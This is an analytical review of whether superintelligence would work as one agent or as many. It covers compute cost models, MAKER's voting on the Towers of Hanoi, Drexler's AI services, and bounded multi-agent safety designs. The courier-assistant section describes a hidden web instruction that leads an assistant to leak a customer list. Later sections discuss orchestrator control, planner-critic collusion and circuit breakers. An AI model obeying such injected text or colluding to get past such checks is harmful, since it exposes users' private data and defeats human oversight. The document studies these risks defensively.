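One of several such obstacles in real systems is that language models tend to become less accurate as their context fills up. Anchan and Sen point out that the theorem by Ao and colleagues assumes the centre has unlimited capacity. *PACE* (2026) notes that Tran and Kiela's bound holds in practice only if the total reasoning budget is fixed and the single agent reasons equally well over longer contexts.

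To test what happens when text is hard to use, Tran and Kiela replaced some of the tokens in the context with random ones and gave Qwen3 a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent was ahead when 30 percent of the tokens were replaced, but the sequential system was clearly better at 70 percent. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic narrowed the single agent's lead but didn't reverse it.

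A defender of Yudkowsky can fairly answer that reading a long context without trouble is part of what "in the limit" means for a superintelligence. But the theorems idealize thinking as well as reading. Real reasoning models can improve their answers by thinking longer about the same evidence, which would gain an ideal Bayesian nothing.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the difference with an intercepted, encrypted message, which may contain full information about an opponent's plans and still be useless to someone who lacks the computing power to decrypt it. For a reader with limited computing power, processing can create usable information, and the data processing inequality no longer holds. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully describes the processing as making existing information easier to use without adding any.

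An agent that passes on a finished calculation can therefore leave the next agent better off than the raw documents would. This doesn't show that groups are better, since a single agent with the same total computing power could do the calculation itself. But the guarantee that a handoff can only do harm no longer holds, even for a superintelligence, because its computing power would also be limited.

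The theorems also cover only errors, not how long the work takes. If an answer loses value over time, a group of agents working in parallel can do better than a single agent that would eventually reach the same answer or a slightly better one.

In the theorem, the centre freely receives every agent's observations. But agents that monitor equipment in different cities may have to act before a distant centre could receive their data, and a hospital may not allow its records to leave the building. *PACE* also points to tasks that need separate contexts, several outside tools running in parallel, or code running in isolation.

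The phrase "on any task, ever" is therefore defensible only if the single agent has all of the group's computing power and information, no deadline, and perfect command of its context. Under those conditions the claim is close to a truism. It gives little guidance about a superintelligence that has a finite number of chips in several places and may well face deadlines.

### Several voices in one model

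Research on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, makes it harder to distinguish one agent from many. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models with the same base. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked their reasoning on 8,262 problems for signs of conversation. After a correction for length, the share of reasoning texts in which the model asked and answered its own questions was 34.5 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for its ordinary counterpart.

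Gemini also tried to tell the voices apart, and counted seven in DeepSeek-R1's attempt to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". One kept suggesting alternatives, and another objected when a suggestion added an idea that wasn't in the original.

Kim and colleagues tested whether this style helps by adjusting a pattern of activity in a smaller DeepSeek model that is linked to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent when they strengthened the pattern, and fell to 23.8 percent when they pushed it the other way. In a separate experiment, they rewarded a small model only for correct answers and proper formatting, but it still began to question and contradict itself more as training went on.

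The count of voices is rough. On transcripts of debates among four people, Gemini matched the words to the right speaker only 69 percent of the time. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its work more often, so ordinary self-checking may explain some of the improvement.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) take the finding as evidence that intelligence is plural. Evans and Agüera y Arcas had also worked on the study. The three argue that training for correct answers alone produced something like a group discussion, so good reasoning is a social process even within one mind. They add that human intelligence advanced through language, writing and institutions, without upgrades to individual brains. They conclude that more powerful AI will come from richer societies of agents and people, and that the idea of one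 titanic mind is almost certainly wrong. They imagine an agent that starts its own group to solve a hard subproblem, with the group disbanding once it has the solution.

The same finding fits Yudkowsky's claim at least as well. Training built the society of thought into a single model, as Yudkowsky said it could, and nobody had to design it. The model held the debate in one context, so every voice could draw on everything the others had written, without summaries that might lose information. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion.

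The study gives a reason to expect different perspectives within a capable AI, but not to put them in separate agents. Evans and colleagues need the further premise that a debate works better across several contexts than within one. Tran and Kiela's debate design comes closest to testing this. With 5,000 thinking tokens, it averaged 42.0 percent, against 42.7 percent for the single agent, so on those questions it made little difference whether the arguing took place between agents or inside one.

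## The case that dividing the work stays necessary

The theorems in favour of a single agent account for errors but not for the resources needed to avoid them. Starting from those resource requirements, Meyerson and Qiu argue that even a superintelligence would have to divide its work.

### One pass as the unit of cost

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token it processes everything in its context once. Engineers call this a forward pass. Meyerson and Qiu treat the pass as the basic unit of work and set its cost at

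cost of one pass = *m* × *n*,

where *m* is the size of the model and *n* is the number of tokens it reads. They base this on the prices of AI companies, which charge in proportion to the number of tokens. They ignore what happens inside the model, so any saving they find comes on top of savings from better models. They also leave out the cost of training, because a system that runs for years on a huge scale will spend far more on running than on learning.

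Their case against the objection about superintelligence then goes as follows:

1. A pass costs more when the model is larger or the input is longer.
2. A large job contains many small parts that a smaller model could do from a short input.
3. Sending every part through the largest model, with the full record attached, wastes resources, and the waste grows with the job.
4. A superintelligence also has finite resources, so if it optimizes its own running it will match the model and the input to each part.

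This is the reasoning behind the remark that a superintelligence wouldn't use its full power to add single digits. Meyerson and Qiu support the general claim with three examples rather than a proof. They call the examples intentionally loose and invite readers to challenge the assumptions.

### Routing among many tasks

Suppose a system has to handle *k* kinds of task, each with a long input and a short answer, such as classifying documents. One generalist model could do them all, or a delegator could read a label at the start of the input and pass the job to one of *k* small specialists. Meyerson and Qiu assume that a model's size grows in proportion to the number of tasks it can do, which makes the generalist *k* times as large as a specialist.

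Suppose there are 100 tasks, specialists with one billion parameters each, and a generalist with 100 billion parameters. The input has 10,000 tokens, including a ten-token label, and the delegator is as large as the generalist.

- **Generalist alone:** 100 billion × 10,000 = 10¹⁵
- **Delegator and specialist:** 100 billion × 10 + 1 billion × 10,000 = 1.1 × 10¹³

The first design uses about 91 times as much compute as the second, and the ratio approaches *k* = 100 as inputs get longer. The delegator's size hardly affects the total because it processes so little text. Meyerson and Qiu conclude that developers should focus on shrinking the specialists and could use the biggest model available as the delegator.

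Proportional growth is a doubtful assumption, and Meyerson and Qiu offer it only as an example. Tasks share skills, and a model that can classify contracts already reads well enough to classify complaints. If size grew with the square root of the number of tasks, the generalist would need only 10 billion parameters, and dividing the work could reduce computation at most tenfold. The reduction depends even more on the task being labeled. A delegator of this size that had to read the whole document to recognize the task would use 10¹⁵ operations, as many as the generalist uses for the entire job.

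The same calculation weakens the addition example. "7 + 5" is at most ten tokens long, so by the time a delegator as large as the generalist has decided to delegate, it has used as much compute as the generalist would have used to answer. Delegation saves compute if one decision covers a million additions or if the delegator is small. A superintelligence would have good reason not to use its full power on bulk additions, but it might sensibly do an occasional one itself.

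Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, argue that specialists would be more accurate as well, because a single model trained on many tasks ends up with compromise parameters that suit each task less well than a specialist's would. Their proof assumes that the tasks are cleanly separated and have different ideal parameters, and their comparison of error rates assumes a router that makes no mistakes. A large enough network might avoid the compromise, since the input usually shows which task it is and different parts of the network can handle different tasks.

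### Many experts in one network

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) points out that most leading language models are now built in roughly that way. They are mixture-of-experts models, such as Kimi K2.5, which has small expert networks. For each token, a router scores the experts, runs the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs.

Kimi K2.5 uses only about one thirty-second of its parameters at a time, so a single agent gets much of the saving that routing provides. Training determines which of the model's experts handles what, without an engineer assigning their roles.

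The saving has limits that separate specialists don't share. The computer still has to hold all the experts in memory. Kimi K2.5 runs eight of them for every token, so each token of "7 + 5" uses the same 32 billion parameters as a token of a difficult proof. A tiny model would need far less computation, and a calculator even less. The design also reduces only *m*, the amount of the model in use, and not *n*, the length of the input. Reducing *n* accounts for most of the savings in the other two examples.

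### Debugging one function at a time

Meyerson and Qiu consider a program with *k* functions of *l* tokens each, for a total of *n* = *kl* tokens, in which *b* of the functions contain a bug. They first imagine a team modelled on a software company. A tester finds one bug, a programmer rewrites the entire program to fix it, and they repeat this until no bugs are left. Both read the full history each time, including every earlier version of the program.

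By bug number *i*, the history is about *i* × *n* tokens long. The tester's reading adds up to *n* + 2*n* + … + *bn*, which grows as *b*²*n*. The programmer must reread the history for each of the *n* tokens it writes, so its total reading grows as *b*²*n*².

Their alternative is to look at one function at a time and rewrite only the faulty ones. Finding the bugs then takes about *kl* computation, and fixing them about *bl*². Compared with the team, this reduces computation by a factor that grows as *b*² for finding bugs and *bk*² for fixing them. With 100 functions (*k*) of 100 tokens each (*l*) and ten bugs (*b*), the formulas give factors of 100 and 100,000. Including the constants that the formulas omit lowers these to about 55 and 40,000, which are still large.

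But both designs have two agents, so the comparison can't show that two are better than one. The table adds two ways a single agent might do the job, assuming it can spot all ten bugs in one reading. The table gives the total tokens processed over all passes, with models of equal size.

| Way of working | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| Tester and programmer with full history | 6 billion |
| One agent rewriting the whole program once | 150 million |
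| One agent rewriting only the ten faulty functions | 10.5 million |
| One function at a time | 0.16 million |

The single agent that rewrites everything uses a fortieth of the team's compute. Working function by function uses far less still, because writing a token no longer requires a pass over the whole program. Either a hundred agents or one agent that clears its context after each function could work this way.

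Meyerson and Qiu also assume that every function comes with a short, complete and correct description of what it should do. They admit this is a strong assumption. Without such descriptions, an agent that sees only one function can miss a bug in the way two functions interact, much as the agent assigned line 83 of the ledger couldn't recognize a reversal.

### Improving a solution block by block

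In the last example, a solution consists of *k* blocks, each right or wrong, and the score is the number of right blocks. Whenever the model rewrites a block, it has a 50 percent chance of getting it right.

If the model rewrites the whole solution each time, all *k* blocks have to come out right in the same attempt, which takes 2^*k* attempts on average. If it works on one block until the score goes up and then moves on, it needs about two attempts per block, or 2*k* in total. For 20 blocks, that is 1,048,576 full rewrites against 40 block rewrites. Each full rewrite also takes 400 times as much computation as a block rewrite, since the model writes 20 times as many tokens and reads 20 times as much for each one. In total, rewriting the whole solution takes about ten million times as much computation as working block by block.

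But the losing method is unusually inefficient because every full rewrite redoes blocks that were already correct and may get them wrong. A capable agent would simply copy those blocks. If it could tell which blocks were wrong and redo only those, it would remove about half of the remaining errors each time and need fewer than six full rewrites on average. If it could see only the score, it could change one block per rewrite and copy the other 19, which would take about 40 rewrites. Either approach eliminates the exponential gap. The rest of the saving comes from not writing out the unchanged blocks again, and a single agent that can edit a file gets much of that too.

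Working block by block requires knowing where the blocks begin and end, and changing them one at a time can fail when the right version of one depends on another. Meyerson and Qiu acknowledge both problems. They use the term *oracle decomposition* for a division of the task that they assume is available, without asking how anyone would find it. For a superintelligence working on a new problem, finding that division could take the most effort.

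### A million steps without an error

The strongest experimental support comes from MAKER, which Meyerson and colleagues built to solve a task of more than a million steps. The task is the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

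A task this long turns tiny error rates into near-certain failure. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9999 percent of the time. Its chance of getting all of them right is

0.999999^1,048,575 ≈ 0.35,

or about 35 percent. The model in MAKER was GPT-4.1 mini, which made roughly one error in 1,000 moves. At that rate, the chance of a perfect run is about 10^−456.

MAKER gives each move to a fresh run of the model. The input contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The system repeats the request for each move until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It throws away answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because the model makes more errors when its answers are long and unfocused.

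If *p* is the chance that a single run is right and *k* is the required lead, and if the wrong runs all agree on one alternative, the vote picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

For *p* = 0.999 this gives:

| Required lead | Errors per move after voting | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35 percent |
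| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9 percent |

MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. Voting helps only if different runs make different mistakes, and they mostly did. In a trial on 10,000 sampled moves, two independent runs never got the same move wrong. There were exceptions, and one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, so the computation for the whole task grows as *s* ln *s*, only slightly faster than the number of steps. Growth stays this slow because each agent makes a single move. Two long sequences of moves rarely match exactly, so voting on them takes much more computation. If each agent made *m* moves, the total would contain the factor 1/*p*^(*m*−1). For *p* = 0.999, this factor is about 2.7 at 1,000 moves per agent and about 22,000 at 10,000.

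A million handoffs are a risk in themselves. Anchan and Sen show that the loss at each handoff has to be around one in a million or less. If a handoff spoiled the run once in 100,000 times, the chance of finishing would be about 1 in 36,000, however good the voting. MAKER meets this condition by passing on the exact position of every disk, but few real jobs have a state that can be described so briefly.

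Meyerson and colleagues say they used the puzzle to test whether language models can carry out a very long series of steps reliably, not to find the solution, which an agent that can run code could get by writing a short program. That is a fair test, but people had already done the hard part of dividing the work. The researchers defined each step as one move and put a known strategy into every prompt. They acknowledge that MAKER tests the execution of a plan and not the insight needed to make one. They also report promising early results on long multiplication from a version that splits up the task itself.

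They also call the result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that a single agent couldn't have achieved it. Their evidence is a set of 2025 tests in which reasoning models began to fail after five or six disks. But a single model that made one error in 100 million moves would finish the 20-disk puzzle 99 percent of the time. Still, at any fixed error rate, a long enough task would bring the failures back. Even a superintelligence would need some way to catch its errors on very long jobs, such as voting among separate runs or checking each step with ordinary code.

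### Long tasks and wide tasks

*On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that seems to generalize the case for using groups of agents. The paper describes a task by its depth *d*, the number of sequential steps, and its width *w*, the number of different skills each step needs. If each skill works with probability *q*, a single agent gets a step right with probability *s* = *q*^*w* and the whole task right with probability *s*^*d*.

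In the group, *N* agents attempt every step. An aggregator, which is another agent, picks the correct answer with probability *r* whenever at least one of them has found it. The group's chance of success is

[*r*(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)]^*d*.

(The printed definition applies *r* only once to the whole task, but, as Anchan and Sen point out, the proofs apply it at every step.)

Suppose each step of a task needs two skills that each work 90 percent of the time, and a group of three agents has an aggregator with *r* = 0.95. Over ten steps, a single agent succeeds 12 percent of the time and the group 56 percent. Over 20 steps, the single agent succeeds 1.5 percent of the time and the group 31 percent. The ratio of the group's success rate to the single agent's rises from about 5 to about 21, and it grows without limit as steps are added. Adding skills to each step raises the ratio less, because with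 *N* agents and *d* steps it can't exceed (*rN*)^*d*.

All the agents in this model attempt the same steps, so they don't divide the work. The group does better because it gets three tries and a judge, while the single agent gets one try. Anchan and Sen therefore read the result as a theorem about extra attempts that require no extra resources and fail independently. Independence is a strong assumption for agents that have just read each other's answers, and an even stronger one if they are copies of one model.

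The theorem also applies only when the group is more accurate than the single agent on each step. Suppose a better model, working as a single agent, gets 99 percent of steps right while the group's aggregator stays at 95 percent. Over ten steps, the single agent succeeds about 90 percent of the time and the group about 60 percent. Whether the group keeps its advantage as models improve depends on how fast the aggregator improves with them.

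Tang and colleagues compared one agent with groups of agents that debated before another agent summarized the result. All the agents used the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and were tested on 900 mathematics problems and 2,500 short writing tasks. The groups' advantage did grow with task depth and, less strongly, with task width. But the single agent was allowed less computation, and the mathematics problems were only two to four levels deep.

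### Teams of unlike models

Extra attempts help more when the agents think differently. For this reason, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo expect major discoveries to come from diverse teams of AI agents rather than from a single superintelligent one. A diverse team tries more hypotheses and pursues unpopular ones for longer. It can also include both bold and careful members, while a single researcher has to trade boldness against care.

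One of their examples is research into the cause of stomach ulcers. An influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria, and most researchers came to blame excess acid. A few kept working on the bacterial theory, which turned out to be correct.

The mathematical support is a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. The idea can be pictured as people searching in fog for the highest point of a landscape, each with different rules for where to step next. Each person gets stuck on some minor hill, but they get stuck on different ones, so another person can continue from where one has stopped. Under the theorem's conditions, a varied group can be expected to beat a group of the best individual searchers, who tend to get stuck in the same places.

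The theorem requires a problem hard enough that every individual sometimes gets stuck. Whenever one does, someone else in the group must be able to make progress, and the group must be able to recognize a better solution. A superintelligence might never get stuck on problems that defeat people, but it would presumably also work on harder ones, where the argument could apply again.

Singer and Garzino Demo don't think one model can get these benefits by arguing with itself, because a critic with the same training has the same gaps. They reject mixture-of-experts models for a similar reason, since the experts learn together towards a single goal. But they also say copies of one model can bring the benefits of diversity if they are assigned different perspectives. Their argument is strongest for teams of models with different training data or architectures. The formal proof that one agent can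 play every part in a group excluded such mixed teams.

Studies of mixed teams have found both benefits and harms. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that diverse systems can outperform uniform ones with far fewer model calls. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that debate can lead to worse answers than no discussion, for instance when a weak model joins a strong one.

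A superintelligence that had only older models to work with would be in the strong model's position. It could train several equally capable models in different ways, but it would have to pay for all that training. Singer and Garzino Demo describe the drawbacks of diversity among AI agents as manageable and often negligible. They mean disagreement and coordination, which are smaller problems for machines than for people, and they don't count the cost of training the team.

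### Dividing the work without agents or designers

Meyerson and Qiu are right that a superintelligence would have to use computing power selectively as long as it is limited. But it could do this without separate agents, by running only a few experts inside one network, clearing its context between subtasks, or handing routine work to ordinary code.

Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, tested a 3D editor that turns typed requests into changes to a scene. At first, a language model had to work out which objects a request referred to and which operation to perform on them. Gowda then moved most of that work into ordinary code and left the model to fill in details, settle ambiguous cases and name unlabelled objects. The comparison covered 88 test requests and nine models, from one with half a billion parameters to Anthropic's Claude Fable.

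The smallest model's overall score rose from 27 to 85 percent, and its average output fell from 1,385 tokens to 26. Claude Fable's overall score rose only from 89 to 90 percent. Its score on choosing the operation fell from 100 to 86 percent, the same as every other model's, because the code now made that choice. Dividing the work can therefore greatly improve a weak model's results while lowering a strong model's score on part of the task. The models still had to name unlabelled objects themselves, and their scores on this ranged from 67 to 100 percent, depending on their ability.

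The speed gained by using separate agents also has a theoretical limit. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) proves, for the type of network used in today's language models, that splitting a task can shorten the longest chain of reasoning only if the agents communicate more. If a fixed amount of communication is enough however long the input gets, one agent can solve the task in a fixed number of steps. Separate agents are still useful for processing inputs too long for one context, for voting, and for teams of differently trained models. Whether fresh contexts justify the handoffs between agents depends on the task and has to be measured.

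Humans don't have to design each part's role either. In *NeuroMAS* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), several copies of a small language model pass text to each other in layers. Nobody tells a copy to be the planner or the critic. Each has its own small set of trainable parameters and learns only from whether the final answer is right. After training, the copies behaved differently depending on their position.

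A system of three copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 56.5 percent of a set of science questions correctly, while a single model with the same training method and the same number of trainable parameters answered 46.0 percent. On programming problems, the scores were 30.5 and 17.7 percent. Three copies do more computing than one, but on algebra problems the system still did better when Lu and colleagues gave the single model as many attempts as the system had copies. They caution that the advantage might disappear if a single model learned to divide the work the same way internally.

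People still decided how many copies to use and how to connect them, and size alone didn't help. On a navigation test, larger systems trained from scratch did worse than smaller ones, while systems grown step by step from a trained core kept improving.

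## The case for keeping human-designed parts for safety

If a superintelligence can divide its own work, efficiency is little reason for people to keep designing the parts. Safety might be a better reason, if boundaries that people chose and can inspect are worth some loss of performance.

### Services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, laid the groundwork for this view in a book-length report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictured superintelligence as a growing collection of services, each doing one kind of task on request, and called the end point Comprehensive AI Services. Writers on AI risk had mostly pictured a single agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself.

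Drexler's example of a bounded service is translation, where the job ends once the translated text is delivered. A superintelligent translator might know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, since all of these help with difficult passages. But Drexler argues that if developers optimize it only for good translations at low cost, it will use that knowledge only to translate. His argument depends on training producing the system its developers were aiming for. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes this, arguing that engineers can't make an AI docile just by wishing for it and that AIs tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective.

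Drexler explains how single services could add up to general ability by imagining all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a patch of the space. The system works out where a new request belongs and passes it to a nearby service. If the request falls into a gap, it goes to a service that develops new services, which is slower and uses more resources. Since the gaps can always be filled this way, the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could.

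Drexler points out that today's superhuman abilities belong to organizations. A chemical company needs chemists, accountants and engineers, whose daily work has little in common. A single agent that did all of it would have to reproduce the same divisions internally, where nobody could see them. Rapid improvement also doesn't require an agent that rewrites itself, because AI research consists of tasks that AI services can do. For example, one service can build a better translation service without either one changing its own code.

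Some of Drexler's predictions have held up well. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with seeing before ChatGPT that powerful AI would first arrive as a set of interacting services. But Drexler also thought it would be surprising if any one network design were best for playing Go, recognizing faces and translating. Language models have since shown that one network can do many jobs, so general ability no longer seems to require a collection of specialists.

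Drexler's later model, the open agency, divides work among roles. Some models propose plans, others criticize and compare them, agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps within a budget and a schedule, and others monitor the results. In his words, "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so the parts don't have to be narrow, and the most capable model available could fill any role. People restrict what each role receives and what it may do. According to *Role Architectures*, another of Drexler's essays, this makes safety easier to achieve, because a model only has to behave acceptably in one role under known conditions, rather than in every possible situation. The open agency is meant for jobs like building a factory or developing a drug. Drexler has no objection to using a single agent to drive a car or play a board game.

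### What makes an agent bounded

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) extends Drexler's approach to parts that plan and respond to incentives. The paper calls an agent bounded with respect to a set of goals when some limit on its information, design, resources or means of action stops it from achieving all of them perfectly, or from doing so without cost. A calculator does the sums it supports about as well as possible, but it is bounded with respect to mathematics as a whole because it can't prove a theorem.

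By this definition, every real agent is bounded for some wide enough set of goals, and a superintelligence would be too. The safety proposal therefore also requires that people set the bounds deliberately. They can limit an agent's information by restricting the data it reads or how much it remembers. They can also limit its tools, its computing budget, and its authority, for instance by requiring approval before it spends money or contacts anyone.

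Hyland and colleagues distinguish hard limits, such as a ban on outside communication, from soft ones, such as a training penalty for too much impact. The difference matters more as the AI becomes more capable. A soft limit has to change what the agent tries to do, but a hard limit can work even if the agent is still trying to do what it forbids.

They accept that their systems will have less general capability for the same computing power, and consider the tradeoff well worth making. They also recommend a single agent for tasks that depend on keeping everything in one context. Their position paper presents arguments but no experiments of its own, so it gives no measure of how much capability would be lost.

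### An assistant in three parts

One of their examples is an office assistant. They say no single agent should have access to private data, untrusted web content and unrestricted outside communication all at once, a combination known as the "lethal trifecta".

Suppose a small firm asks its AI assistant to find a new courier and request a quote for its usual shipments. The assistant searches the web, looks up past shipments in the customer records and emails a courier. One web page contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to a stranger. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden instruction. A single agent doing the whole task could then leak the list, because it can both read the customer records and send email.

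The firm could split the job like this:

| Part | Reads private records | Reads the web | Sends messages | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web reader | No | Yes | No | Courier's name, price and email address |
| Records reader | Yes | No | No | Number of parcels a month |
| Sender | No | No | Yes | Standard email with the blanks filled in |

Ordinary code passes each part's output to the next and rejects any output that doesn't fit the required form. An employee confirms each new recipient.

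The hidden instruction now reaches only the web reader, which has no customer list and can't send messages. The worst the web reader can do is report a false price or give the stranger's address as the courier's. If the employee doesn't notice, the stranger learns how many parcels the firm sends each month.

The data processing inequality makes handoffs worse for accuracy, but it helps the firm here because the sender can't reveal more about the records than it has received. A whole number from 0 to 999 carries at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, while a list of 1,000 customers at 50 characters each takes 400,000 bits as plain text. This limit holds however intelligent the sender is, as long as it has no other source of information about the customers. The firm also has to cap the number of emails, since each one could carry another ten bits.

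The protection comes from the narrow messages. If the web reader could write free text to the records reader, it might pass on the hidden instruction. If the records reader could also write free text to the sender, the three parts would be nearly as exposed as the single assistant.

Because of the split, the firm can miss facts that only emerge from combining both sources, a loss it has accepted on purpose. For example, if the courier's website offers a discount to members of a trade association, and only the private records show that the firm is a member, neither reader can tell that the firm qualifies.

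### What the boundaries are good for

Hyland and colleagues argue that boundaries make a system easier to verify. Showing that the single assistant will never leak the customer list would require establishing how an opaque network behaves on any text it might read. For the divided assistant, the answer depends largely on whether the sender has a password for the records and whether the form accepts anything besides a number. An auditor can check both without understanding the models.

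Boundaries also help locate faults. If the email says 400 parcels when the firm sends 40, the firm can check the log to see whether the records reader got the number wrong or the sender changed it. It can then repair that part and leave the others running. This works less well when each part did its job and the harm arose from the combination, or when privacy rules keep the auditor from reading the messages. Hyland and colleagues list both as open problems.

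Their argument about power concerns the people who control AI. A single system tends to put data, tools and authority under one operator, so anyone who takes control of it gets all three. With separate parts, the firm could run the records reader itself and rent the other two from different suppliers. They say this would make power easier to contest, though it wouldn't remove political risk. But the benefit depends on the parts having separate owners, and one company could own them all.

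Adding more checkers can also help but, as with the votes in MAKER, only if they make different mistakes. Hyland and colleagues warn that shared training data and tools make checkers more likely to all miss the same bad requests.

### Would competition remove them?

Even if boundaries work, developers may not keep them. Tool AIs, for example, only supply information and leave every action to people. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that they will probably lose to agents that act for themselves.

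Part of the argument is economic. If human approval takes up a fraction *h* of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading system that spends half its time waiting for a person can become at most twice as fast, and one that spends 5 percent of its time waiting can become at most 20 times as fast. People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern reports that in chess tournaments where people played with the help of programs, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games by about 2007. Regulation and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

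Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from and how long to work on a problem. An agent can always decline to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. Like the argument that one agent can imitate any group, this is only about performance. It doesn't show that agents are safe, because an agent that can decline to act may still act when it shouldn't.

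The point about intelligence is a weak objection to bounded agents, because they can make such choices within their own tasks. All three parts of the courier assistant are agents. The economic point, however, applies to them because approvals and checks take time.

Drexler replies that speed matters most in tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or trading shares. Strategic decisions leave time to think, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. He expects senior decision makers to keep the authority to choose, since giving it up would bring growing risks for shrinking benefits. This argument is persuasive for a few large decisions, like whether to build a factory, but less so when an AI takes thousands of small actions an hour that together have a large effect.

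In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out that careful checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so safer agents may lose business to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that let certified agents charge more, but concede that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. Hyland and colleagues hope regulation will help, since the EU's AI Act puts its heaviest obligations on broad general-purpose models.

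Gwern's economic argument is a good reason to expect developers to drop costly boundaries if nobody requires them. It doesn't show that the boundaries fail to protect people, and it strengthens the case for requiring them.

### The part that hands out the work

In the courier example, ordinary code can pass the outputs along because someone has already worked out how to divide the job. An unfamiliar job needs an orchestrator that understands all of it. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that if this orchestrator can also read everything and use every tool, the system again has a single all-powerful agent, at a higher level.

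They also propose limiting the orchestrator. It could have authority only to assign tasks, under rules that others can read, and would have to refer dangerous decisions to people. Several independent orchestrators could check each other, or different institutions could each control part of the process. In the courier firm, an orchestrator could decide that the job needs a web search and a records check without seeing the results of either.

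This works best when the orchestrator can plan without seeing the sensitive details. That is harder in a research project, because the orchestrator needs each result to decide what to do next. Drexler's distinction between labour and competence helps, since a very capable planner need not have the authority to carry out its plans. But people may come to approve whatever it proposes, which would give it that authority in practice.

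In an exchange with Drexler, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, objected to splitting a system into services. He expected the split either to leave out the core of intelligence or to put so much of it in one part that controlling that part would pose the whole problem of controlling a superintelligence.

The open agency relies on competing planners and critics to deal with such a part. Drexler argues that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people, and that deliberate diversity among AIs can almost guarantee that attempts to collude against people will fail. This addresses the worry about collusion better than it addresses Soares's objection. If one planner is far more capable than its critics, even honest and independent critics may miss what is wrong with its plan.

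### Abilities that don't come apart

Limiting an agent's abilities is harder than limiting its access. A model that can find security flaws to repair them can also find flaws to exploit, and planning and persuasion can serve good or bad purposes. Hyland and colleagues admit that it may not be possible to fully separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. They also leave open whether developers can restrict one ability, such as planning far ahead, without the agent compensating in some other way.

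Supporters of human-designed parts propose separating an agent's knowledge from the other things it would need to cause harm. An agent could know how to do something without having the authority to do it, and a different agent could approve the actions it proposes. For example, a model that finds security flaws could work on a copy of the software, with no connection to the outside world, and report only to the people who maintain it.

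This is a sensible, less ambitious alternative to building agents that lack dangerous abilities altogether. It protects against an AI that would misuse its own knowledge, but not against maintainers who misuse the report. Drexler counts the help that AI services could give malicious people among the main risks of his model. Because the danger in that case is the system's output, someone has to control who receives it.

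### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

Hyland and colleagues imagine a safe level for each ability, such as planning or coding, and a group of specialists that can do a job together without any of them exceeding a safe level. They concede that moderate levels of several abilities may be dangerous in combination. Groups of agents may also break into computer systems that no member could break into alone, and testing the agents one at a time would miss this.

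Tomašev and colleagues suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. In their example, one agent assigns the work for a financial report, another finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and another runs the analysis. None of them could produce the report alone. As agents learn to find and hire each other, such combinations might cover more kinds of work until the network could do nearly all of them.

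This is close to Drexler's account of how services combine, except that nobody has to be in charge. There might also be no clear moment when the network became generally intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve tasks no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They worry less about systems that developers build from parts on purpose, because those developers can at least add safeguards.

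For the rest, they propose that agents trade services in a controlled market, separated from the open internet. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and a registered role that determined which tools and data it could use. An agent that runs code would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway to contact one that holds data. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt activity if, say, one group suddenly began to monopolize computing power.

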